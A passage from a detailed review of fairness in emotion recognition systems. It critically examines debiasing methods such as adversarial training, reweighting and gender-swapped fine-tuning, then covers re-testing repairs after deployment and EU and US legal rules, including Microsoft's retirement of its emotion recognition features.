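For gender, this loss is 0.69 if the branch gives each gender a probability of 50%, and 1.20 if it gives 90% and 10%. It therefore rewards uncertainty, whereas a reversed gradient can also reward confident wrong answers. A second loss keeps training the branches to predict the attributes, because otherwise they could output 50% regardless of the features.

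The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven expressions. All three models were trained on the original images and on rotated, cropped and mirrored copies of them.

| Group | Plain | Attribute-aware | Disentangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 72.3% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| Women | 74.1% | 74.1% | 74.4% |
| 0–3 | 80.2% | 71.9% | 65.0% |
| 4–19 | 61.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% |
| 20–39 | 74.9% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
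| 40–69 | 73.8% | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| 70 and over | 60.8% | 54.3% | 62.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the disentangled model is the fairest. They measure fairness by dividing the worst group's accuracy by the best group's, so 100% means no gap. For gender, this score rose from 97.6% with the plain model to 99.7% with the disentangled one, but the plain model's gap of 1.8 points was smaller than its standard error of about 2.5 points.

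For age, the score rose from 75.8% to 81.4%, mostly because accuracy for the youngest children fell by 15 points. If their accuracy had stayed at 80.2%, the score would have risen to only 77.6%. The age results are also extremely noisy, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The test set has 92 images of people aged 70 and over, including three angry and three fearful faces. Classifying one of those six faces differently changes the group's average accuracy by 4.8 points, more than three times the group's improvement from 60.8% to 62.2%.

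The versions trained without altered copies show even more clearly that the age score can improve without helping anyone. Disentangling raised it from 77.7% to 82.1%, but accuracy hardly changed for people aged 70 and over (51.3% to 51.6%) and fell by 2.5 to 6.9 points in every younger group.

On CelebA, a much larger dataset where the task was only to detect smiles, the three models performed almost identically. Each had an overall accuracy of 92.9% or 93.0%, and the gap between younger and older people was 2.5 points for the plain model and 1.9 for the disentangled one.

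*Balancing the Scales* (Rizvi, Seth and Narang, 2024) uses an adversarial network to bring the features of different groups closer together, and a second network that reconstructs the image so that the features keep information about the expression. On RAF-DB, it reports 70.1% accuracy for people aged 70 and over and 77.0% for those aged 20 to 39. Both figures are higher than Xu's, but the networks differ in many other ways, so the improvement may not come from hiding age. The result for older people again depends on a few angry and fearful faces.

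### Equal label frequencies with unequal errors

In *EMO-Debias*, Lin and colleagues tested adversarial training on the same data as their other repairs, again at a gender ratio of 1:20.

| Dataset and encoder | Repair | Macro F1 | Label frequency gap | True-positive gap | False-positive gap | F1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast, WavLM | None | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
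| MSP-Podcast, XLSR | None | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| CREMA-D, WavLM | None | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| | Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| CREMA-D, XLSR | None | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| | Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

A version with three gender classifiers performed about as badly. Checking only demographic parity would have made the repair look successful, even though every gap in error rates grew.

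The label-frequency identity shows what this means for the gender that the model serves worse. If an emotion is equally common among women and men, with base rate b, then

difference in label frequency = b × difference in true-positive rate + (1 − b) × difference in false-positive rate

When the left side is close to zero, the two differences on the right must have opposite signs. The gender whose emotions the model misses more often must also get more false alarms. Here is an example with the gaps reported for WavLM on MSP-Podcast and a base rate of 36%:

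| | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Label frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-served gender | 80% | 15% | 38% |
| Worse-served gender | 28% | 44% | 38% |

The gaps of 52 and 29 points run in opposite directions. Unless the better-served gender's true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by at least 81 points, the model does worse than guessing for the other gender, because it predicts the emotion less often when it is present than when it is absent.

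The published gaps are so large that they may be wrong. They imply that accuracy on the yes-or-no question for a typical emotion differs by about 37 points between genders. Since overall accuracy was 75%, accuracy would have to be roughly 94% for one gender and 56% for the other. No model in the benchmark exceeded 75% overall on this dataset, and hiding information from a model is unlikely to raise its accuracy to 94% for either gender.

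On CREMA-D, the F1 gap is also almost the same as F1, at 0.66 and 0.64 with WavLM and 0.68 and 0.67 with XLSR. We would expect this if the evaluation code had counted one gender's scores as zero. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why the label frequency gaps are small but not zero.

Adversarial training is still likely to do badly on this data. In the MSP-Podcast training data, 47% of women's clips are sad, compared with 0.4% of men's, and 56% of men's clips are neutral. To give both genders similar features, an encoder would have to make many of the women's sad clips look like men's neutral ones. The emotion classifier would then confuse sad clips with neutral ones.

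Lin and colleagues suggest a different cause. They argue that removing gender information disrupts the links between emotions that occur together in a clip, which matters only if a model can give a clip several labels. But they kept only clips in which more than half of the listeners had chosen the same emotion, so there was comparatively little overlap between emotions to disrupt.

### Where adversarial training helped

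*Is It Still Fair?* reports much better results for models that answer one question at a time, such as "angry or not". The researchers trained the models on English podcasts, adapted them to Mandarin podcasts and tested them on both. The table shows the gap averaged over four emotions.

| Repair | English, label frequency | English, equalised odds | Mandarin, label frequency | Mandarin, equalised odds |
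|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Reweighting | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Adversarial | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial, with genders matched across languages | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Reweighting used only the English data and helped less in Mandarin. The adversarial methods used recordings and gender labels from both languages, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding gender.

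The effect on accuracy is unclear. For the last method, the paper reports that overall recall on the Mandarin clips fell by 1.2 to 2.5 points, but its separate figures for women and men, averaged over the emotions, rose by about 6 and 3 points. For every emotion, the overall figure is also higher than the figure for either gender, which would be very odd if the women's and men's clips had a similar mix of emotions.

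The size and direction of the original gaps could explain why adversarial training worked here. Without a repair, the models in Mandarin gave the label to one gender about 55 points more often than to the other. A gap that large usually means both the true-positive and the false-positive rate are higher for that gender, so equalising label frequencies narrows both gaps. In *EMO-Debias*, label frequencies differed by only about 8 points per emotion before the repair, so there was much less room for improvement.

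The training data also differed. *Is It Still Fair?* used almost equal numbers of clips from women and men and did not make any emotion artificially rare in either gender. Running the same adversarial method on balanced and skewed versions of one dataset, first with one label per clip and then with several, would show how much the balance of the data matters.

### Training on swapped copies

Another approach is to show the model each example twice, the second time with the gender changed but the same emotion label. For text, *Human-Imitating Metrics for Training and Evaluating Privacy Preserving Emotion Recognition Models* (2021) replaces "he" with "she", "his" with "hers" and so on. This doubles the training data without adding information about emotions. Someone also has to compile the word list, and some of the new sentences make no sense. For speech, *CO-VADA* (2025) similarly uses voice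 conversion to give a clip another speaker's voice while keeping its emotional content.

Training a model on copies of texts with the gendered words swapped teaches it to ignore the swap, but it can still infer gender from other clues, such as what a person writes about.

Herbert and colleagues used the language model Mistral to compare fine-tuning on gender-swapped copies with three changes to the prompt. One prompt told the model to disregard any gender bias. Another added the same example twice, once about a woman and once about a man, with identical emotions. The third asked for step-by-step reasoning. For fine-tuning, they took 100 image descriptions, made a woman's and a man's version of each, and repeated every version ten times, each time with the emotion labels in a different order.

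They then put each version of the model through the word-swap test described earlier, with 1,000 other descriptions and 26 emotions.

| Repair | Significant emotions | Mean chi-square | Labels for women | Labels for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.90 | 3,008 | 2,920 |
| Instruction | 1 | 0.74 | 3,192 | 3,120 |
| Examples | 5 | 1.73 | 5,204 | 5,106 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 0.87 | 8,711 | 8,488 |
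| Fine-tuning | 0 | 0.31 | 5,739 | 5,711 |

Herbert and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reduce the bias and that prompts can't. But there was hardly any bias to reduce, since chance could easily explain Mistral's single significant result. The difference between no significant results after fine-tuning and one after prompting therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning works or that prompts don't.

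The mean chi-square is better evidence for fine-tuning. Its drop from 0.90 to 0.31 suggests that the model gave more similar labels to the two versions of a description. However, the researchers did not check whether those labels were correct, and a model that gave every description the same labels would have got a perfect score. The fine-tuned model also gave almost twice as many labels as before.

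The examples may have done some harm. If the 26 tests were independent, five or more significant results would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But no single result remains significant after correcting for multiple tests, and the model also gave 1.7 times as many labels, which makes small differences easier to detect. The role-playing prompts described earlier would be a better test of these repairs, because they produced large differences between women and men.

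### Speakers, listeners and individuals

Hiding the speaker's gender does not correct labels that depend on who was listening. In *Tutorial on Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Emotion Recognition Systems*, Chien and Lee give an example of a clip that three women rated "happy" and two men rated "neutral". The dataset uses the majority label, "happy". With one more man and one fewer woman, the label might have been "neutral".

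Chien and Lee (2023), in *Achieving Fair Speech Emotion Recognition via Perceptual Fairness*, tried to remove the influence of listeners' gender from a model trained on IEMOCAP. A recording doesn't contain its listeners' gender, so the adversarial classifier apparently predicts whether the women's or the men's view prevailed in the vote. Another loss brings the features of the two groups of clips closer together.

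The gap in label frequencies narrowed for all five emotions, for instance from 0.43 to 0.13 for happiness. Mean F1 fell from 74.0% to 71.3%. F1 fell 9 points for neutral clips and rose 7 points for frustration. Chien and Lee describe the drop in F1 as slight on clips where women and men agreed, but they leave sadness out of the losses they list, even though its F1 fell from 88.5% to 80.0%. They report no true-positive gap, so the study can't show whether error rates became more equal.

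A second stage lets the user choose between the emotion women would hear and the emotion men would hear. This is a good alternative to hiding the disagreement between them, because the user can see when the answer depends on the listener. In IEMOCAP, though, only four women and two men rated the clips, so the "male" setting reproduces the judgement of two people.

Researchers have also used adversarial training to hide the speaker's gender and reduce the influence of the raters' gender in the same model. The two biases have to be measured separately, since a model can treat female and male speakers alike while its predictions still match male raters' labels more often than female raters' labels.

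Making results more equal across groups can also make a model less consistent for individuals. In *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness*, Chien and Lee (2024) gradually increased the share of disputed clips from which they removed the raters' gender. They measured individual fairness with a consistency score that compared each clip with the 20 clips whose features were most similar. As the gap in label frequencies narrowed, consistency fell, especially once they had removed the raters' gender from more than 70% of the disputed clips.

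The loss stayed below 4% in IEMOCAP but reached about 20% in the Mandarin podcasts, which 89 people had rated. Chien and Lee attribute the larger loss to the greater variety of raters. The score may also fall simply because an encoder that loses information about emotions will place unrelated clips next to each other.

*Only Subsets Matters* (2026) first reduces bias by speaker gender during training, then adjusts the predictions so that similar clips get similar results. Most clips benefit, but a small number remain hard to classify fairly. These clips vary more in sound, have unusual emotion ratings and come disproportionately from particular speakers. Measuring the gap between women and men doesn't show whether a system repeatedly fails the same few people.

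Chou, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *An Inter-Speaker Fairness-Aware Speech Emotion Regression Framework*, try to equalise results between individual speakers. They group clips with similar voices and treat each group as one speaker, so they don't need to know who is speaking.

### When a model should know the group

The case for using age is strongest when ageing changes how an expression looks. Suppose half the faces in each age group are sad and half neutral. The corners of the mouth turn down in 90% of sad faces at any age, in 10% of younger people's neutral faces and in 50% of older people's. A model that relies on the mouth and has no information about age will wrongly label 10% of younger people's neutral faces and 50% of older people's as sad.

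Adversarial training doesn't solve this problem. In the example, 50% of younger faces and 70% of older ones have a downturned mouth, so the mouth gives some information about age. To hide age, the encoder would have to remove some of the detail about the mouth, and the model would then miss more sadness in everyone. A model that can recognise age could instead require a second sign, such as raised inner eyebrows, before labelling an older face sad. Adding a fixed amount to each group's scores, as Xu's attribute-aware model does, is a poor substitute because it would reduce false alarms about older people only by missing more sadness.

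The experiments on faces mostly support using age information. Besides their own results with age weights, Gaya-Morey and colleagues cite a study in which training on age-specific data raised accuracy by 22%. They also mention a method that smooths away signs of ageing but keeps the structure of the face. This could work better than blurring the features if the smoothing removes wrinkles and leaves the expression intact.

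Hiding gender makes more sense when gender affects only the labels. Of the AffectNet smiles described earlier, annotators labelled 86% of women's and 78% of men's "happy". If bias explained the whole difference, a model that could tell women from men would learn to repeat it. With equal numbers of women and men, a model that couldn't tell them apart would label about 82% of each group's smiles "happy".

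The model without the bias would then do worse in an audit against the same labels. Its scores would seem 4 points too low for women and 4 points too high for men, while the biased model would seem perfectly calibrated for both.

However, gender affects pitch as well as the labels, so a speech model loses useful information if it has no measure of what pitch is normal for the speaker. A recording of the speaker's calm voice, if the system has one, would be a better reference than gender.

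A model can favour the emotions of one group even when its input omits the person's gender. Herbert and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Mistral on 200 descriptions of women and another on 200 descriptions of men, then gave both the same 1,000 descriptions with gender removed. The first copy still used "suffering" more often than the second (79 times against 20) and "fear" less often (23 against 59). Some of this difference may come from the scenes in the training descriptions.

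To decide whether a model should use age or gender, a developer needs some labels that don't depend on observers, such as self-reports. If downturned mouths go with reported sadness less often in older people than in younger ones, the model should take age into account. If women and men with the same smile report being equally happy and only the annotators' labels differ, using gender would preserve the annotators' bias.

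## Checking that a repair holds, and the rules on using the system

A test on one dataset shows that a repair works for the people, recording conditions and labels in that dataset. Before relying on the repair, a developer has to test it again on data from the setting where the system will run, and check whether the law allows using the system there.

### Why a closed gap can reopen

Most repairs fit a model to patterns in particular data. Reweighting depends on how often each emotion occurs in each group of the training set, and separate cut-offs depend on each group's scores. If those patterns change, the repair no longer fits.

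Suppose a system gives angry younger faces an average anger score of 70 and angry older faces an average of 60, with a standard deviation of 12 in both groups. A developer sets the cut-off at 60 for younger people and 50 for older people, so the system detects 80% of angry faces in each group. Then a customer installs it in a dim corridor, where scores drop by 2 points for younger faces and 8 for older ones, perhaps because shadows deepen wrinkles. The system now detects 75% of angry younger faces and 57% of angry older ones. If both groups' scores had dropped equally, the detection rates would have stayed equal.

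Standard methods for adapting a model to a new setting can make bias worse, according to research cited in *FairSAM* (2025), a paper on classifying poor-quality images.

*Is It Still Fair?* (Upadhyay, Chien and Lee, 2025) describes a similar problem, in which reweighting the English data helped less on Mandarin podcasts. The table shows the paper's results for anger. Balanced accuracy, the mean true-positive rate of the two classes, is 50% for a model that guesses.

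| Test clips | Repair | Balanced accuracy, men | Balanced accuracy, women | Label frequency gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | None | 65.4% | 68.3% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| English | Reweighting | 59.9% | 63.4% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Mandarin | None | 58.0% | 71.8% | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Mandarin | Reweighting | 49.9% | 58.4% | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Reweighting cut the equalised odds gap by more than half in English but by only about a tenth in Mandarin. The label frequency gap shrank in Mandarin, but the repaired model was no better than guessing at whether a man was angry. A second table in the paper gives 53% for men and 45% for women for what seems to be the same model, so it's unclear whether the model did worse for men or for women. Both tables show that it was poor at recognising anger in Mandarin.

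Even the direction of a gender gap can change between datasets. *EMOVOME* (2024), which introduces a collection of spontaneous Spanish speech, cites one Spanish study with slightly higher accuracy for women and two with higher accuracy for men. The first study had only one speaker of each gender.

In *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models*, Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained on one age group works on another. They work at Ellipsis Health, a company that develops such models. People talked to an app about topics such as their home life, and the model predicted from a transcript whether they would score at least 10 on a depression questionnaire. The speakers in the training data were 18 to 65 years old, with an average age of 30. The researchers then ran the model, without retraining, on 687 sessions with 161 people from a retirement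 community.

| | AUC, general population | AUC, older population |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.828 | 0.761 |
| Women | 0.827 | 0.784 |
| Men | 0.825 | 0.752 |

The gap between women and men grew from 0.002 to 0.032, but this could easily be chance. With only 254 sessions from older men, the standard error of the difference is at least 0.04. The overall drop is more convincing, and it seems to grow with age, since the AUC was 0.782 for people aged 46 to 65 in the retirement community sample and 0.688 for those over 65. Part of the drop may be due to session length rather than age, because the older people's sessions averaged about 450 words and the general population's about 800.

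Rutowski and colleagues call the loss modest and point out that the AUC was 0.82 for older people whose questionnaire results stayed on the same side of the threshold in every session. Using only this group makes the model look better than it is, because people close to the threshold are hard to classify at any age and a clinic can't know in advance who they will be.

The AUC also can't show whether a cut-off chosen for one group works for another. The model detected depression in 71% of the relevant sessions with older women and 70% of those with older men, compared with 76% and 74% in the general population. These figures apparently use a separate cut-off for each group, chosen so that the rates of missed cases and false alarms are equal. A product with one cut-off for everybody could miss depression in many more older people, or raise many more false alarms about them.

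### How to re-test a repair

Before collecting any data, the auditor should write down the metric, the groups, the cut-off, the largest acceptable gap and the lowest acceptable rate for each group. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to pick whichever metric improved. The adversarial models in *EMO-Debias* would have passed a test of label frequencies but failed on every error rate.

The test then needs new data, from people whose data the developer did not use to train the model, tune it or choose between repairs. Suppose a developer tries nine equally good repairs, and the measured improvement of each has an independent random error of 2 points. The repair that scores best will look about 3 points better than it is, and only a test on new people can reveal this.

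Fresh data should also come from the intended setting, with the same cameras or microphones and a similar mix of ages. But if the labels in that setting are biased, a test that matches it exactly will be biased too. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) suggests first deciding which effects of group membership on the data are fair. The fairest model is then the one that would classify best on data without the unfair effects, even if no such data exist. For smiles that annotators label differently on women and men, this suggests using people's own reports of their emotions as the labels.

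A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large, so the repair should pass only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the limit. For example, suppose the limit is 5 points and the system detects about 80% of angry faces in both groups. With 114 angry faces per group, as in FACES, the interval extends about 10 points either side of the measured gap, so even a measured gap of zero would fail. With about 1,370 angry faces per group, it extends 3 points either side, so a measured gap of up to 2 points would pass.

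The report should give the detection rates for both groups, before and after the repair, on the same fresh examples. Suppose the original system detects anger in 85% of angry younger faces and 70% of angry older ones. One repair changes these rates to 84% and 80%, and another changes them to 71% and 69%. If a minimum of, for example, 78% for each group had been set in advance, it would rule out the second repair despite its smaller gap.

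After release, most of the system's outputs have no human label to compare them with, so the operator has to monitor error rates indirectly. It is easy to track how often the system assigns each emotion label to each group. If the share of older drivers who get a stress warning rises from 10% to 15%, they may be more stressed, or the system may be raising more false alarms. A change like this is a reason to have people label a new sample.

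Missed cases are harder to monitor because people rarely complain about an alert they never got. To find them, the operator has to label a random sample of the examples the system didn't flag. If 2% of the unflagged messages show distress, the operator has to label about 2,500 of them to find 50 misses.

Recording image or sound quality for each group also helps. Microsoft reports in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* (2022) that some errors that customers of its face service had attributed to unfairness came from dark or blurry images, and that such images can be more common in some groups. In such cases, better lighting may help more than retraining. The operator should repeat the full test whenever the model, the equipment or the user population changes.

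### How errors become harm

Whether an error harms someone depends on how the model's output is used and what care people received before. Suppose a health service uses a model like Rutowski's to decide which older patients a nurse should phone. The model would miss about three in ten of those with depression. These patients lose a call if the nurse used to phone everyone. If nobody phoned before, they are no worse off, but they get less help than the patients the model detects.

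The TalkLife study found that text systems miss more emotional posts by men than by women. A service that used such a system to find people in distress would probably overlook more men, though there seems to be no published case of a man going without help for this reason.

The evidence on detecting drowsiness in drivers is similar. Drowsiness isn't an emotion, but camera-based detectors also have to interpret a face. New cars in the EU have had to include a drowsiness warning since July 2024, though many rely on steering rather than a camera. *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, published in November 2026 by the European research project ALFIE, describes tests of six camera-based detectors on about 2,000 images. One missed 31% of drowsy women and 15% of drowsy men, a difference that its overall accuracy did not reveal. The two with the best average fairness scores performed close to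 the level of guessing.

If a woman and a man each drove drowsy 100 times, that detector would fail to warn her about 31 times and him about 15 times. Nobody has shown that such a gap caused a crash. The risk to older drivers is even more speculative, because the project did not test age. But it found that detectors performed significantly worse on people with glasses in 9 of 12 configurations, and older people wear glasses more often. A system that monitors stress or anger could also harm older drivers if it misreads their resting faces and they learn to ignore its warnings after repeated false alarms.

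Applicants in a video interview spend much of the time listening with a neutral face. The AffectNet models in Wang's audit mistook older people's neutral faces for sad or angry ones, and hiring software built on a model that makes this mistake could easily score older applicants as less friendly. This, too, is plausible but undocumented, and there seems to be no published case in which emotion recognition was shown to have kept older applicants from getting a job.

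### What EU law bans

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. *Recital 44*, on the European Commission's website, justifies the ban by citing "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". These are much the same criticisms as those in the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues. The recital adds that the systems may discriminate, and that employees and students are in a weak position to object.

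The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, the ban on use in work and education also covers recruitment and admissions. The exceptions for medical and safety purposes are narrow. A therapeutic system must be a certified medical device, and general monitoring for stress or burnout doesn't qualify. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing fraud or theft is not enough.

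The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The Act also limits its definition of emotion recognition systems to those that use biometric data, and it classes any that are not banned as high-risk. The table shows how these rules apply to several uses.

| Use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring job applicants' enthusiasm from their faces | Banned |
| Inferring call-centre employees' moods from their voices | Banned |
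| Inferring callers' moods from their voices | Allowed, high-risk |
| Flagging angry customer emails | Not covered by the ban or by the definition of emotion recognition |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue | Not emotion recognition |
| Detecting a smile without inferring a feeling | Not emotion recognition |

The draft guidelines on high-risk systems also cover smartwatches that infer feelings from data such as heart rate, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*.

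The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the AI Act doesn't distinguish emotions from moods, or settle whether the ban covers meeting software that transcribes speech and infers emotions only as a secondary function. The definition of biometric data is also disputed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data is biometric only if it can uniquely identify a person. If that definition applied, many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the ban, because they don't need to identify people. The Commission's guidelines use the AI Act's broader definition.

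The rules on emotion recognition leave out text, so a service that scans posts for distress has no duties under them, even if it overlooks far more men than women. Text analysis can still count as high-risk for another reason, for example if an employer uses it to rank applicants.

### What high-risk systems will have to do

Providers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that meet quality criteria. They must also look for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition systems. The AI Act doesn't prescribe a fairness metric or a maximum gap, so providers have to choose and justify a criterion.

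Systems on the market before that date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. If retraining an old system to reduce bias counted as a significant change, the exemption could give companies a reason not to retrain it.

ALFIE predicts that the Act will require developers of driver monitoring systems to test for discrimination. This seems too optimistic for safety components of cars. EU vehicle rules are on a list of product laws for which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and those articles do not include the duties on data and bias. Those duties would have to be added through the vehicle rules. A camera that infers a driver's anger might still count separately as an emotion recognition system, in which case the 2027 date would apply.

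### Using age and gender data to test for bias

The GDPR gives special protection to certain kinds of data, including health and ethnic origin, but not to age or gender. A company can therefore process age and gender data for bias testing under the ordinary rules. It needs a legal basis, has to tell people what it is doing and may not collect more than it needs. An exact birth date, for instance, is usually unnecessary if the audit compares ten-year age groups.

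Other parts of an audit can involve specially protected data. Answers to a depression questionnaire are health data, and information about gender could reveal health data if it shows that someone has had medical treatment to transition. The 2026 amendment allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and extends this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The conditions are strict:

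- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The company protects the data, for example with pseudonyms, and restricts access to them.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

These conditions make repeated testing harder. A company that deletes its test data after a repair can't use the data to check the next version, and the ban on access by others could complicate outside audits. Neither problem arises in this form for age and gender alone.

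Data protection law can also stop a system even without evidence of an error gap. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that in 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers in voice recordings. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The case doesn't show that the system worked worse for women or older people.

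### Discrimination law in the United States

US federal law has no general ban on emotion recognition at work, so employers mainly have to consider discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits sex discrimination in employment, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects people aged 40 and over. An employer can violate either law unintentionally by using a tool that rejects one group much more often than another.

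This comparison counts how many people from each group get through, so it resembles demographic parity more than equal error rates. Under Title VII, an employer can defend unequal results by showing that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business. For age, the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier. Some federal appeals courts have ruled that job applicants, unlike employees, can't sue over unintentional age discrimination. An older applicant whose face the software misreads therefore has weaker protection than a woman in the same position.

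In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give cases of unintentional discrimination low priority. The order did not change the statutes, and people can still file their own lawsuits against employers.

Since 1991, Title VII has also prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by sex on employment tests. A US employer therefore can't use separate cut-offs for women and men to equalise true-positive rates on such a test, even if that is the most accurate repair. Changing the training data so that one cut-off works for both is legally safer.

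### Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft added emotion recognition to its face service in March 2017, according to *What's new in Azure Face*. In June 2022, it announced that it would retire the feature, along with those that inferred gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers could no longer get access from that point, and existing customers could keep using the features until 30 June 2023.

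Microsoft gave several reasons in its 2022 statement. It said that researchers don't agree on a definition of emotions, and that the link between expressions and feelings doesn't generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups. It was also concerned about privacy, and about customers using inferred traits to stereotype people or deny them services. These objections would remain even if every group had the same error rate. The company kept the features for controlled accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, its app for people who are blind or have low vision.

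Microsoft has since relaxed the policy on age but not on emotion or gender. The service's documentation page *Face detection, attributes, and input data* lists emotion and gender as retired but age as "limited", meaning customers can ask for access if they have a responsible use for it. The change log, which runs to March 2026, lists no return of emotion or gender recognition.
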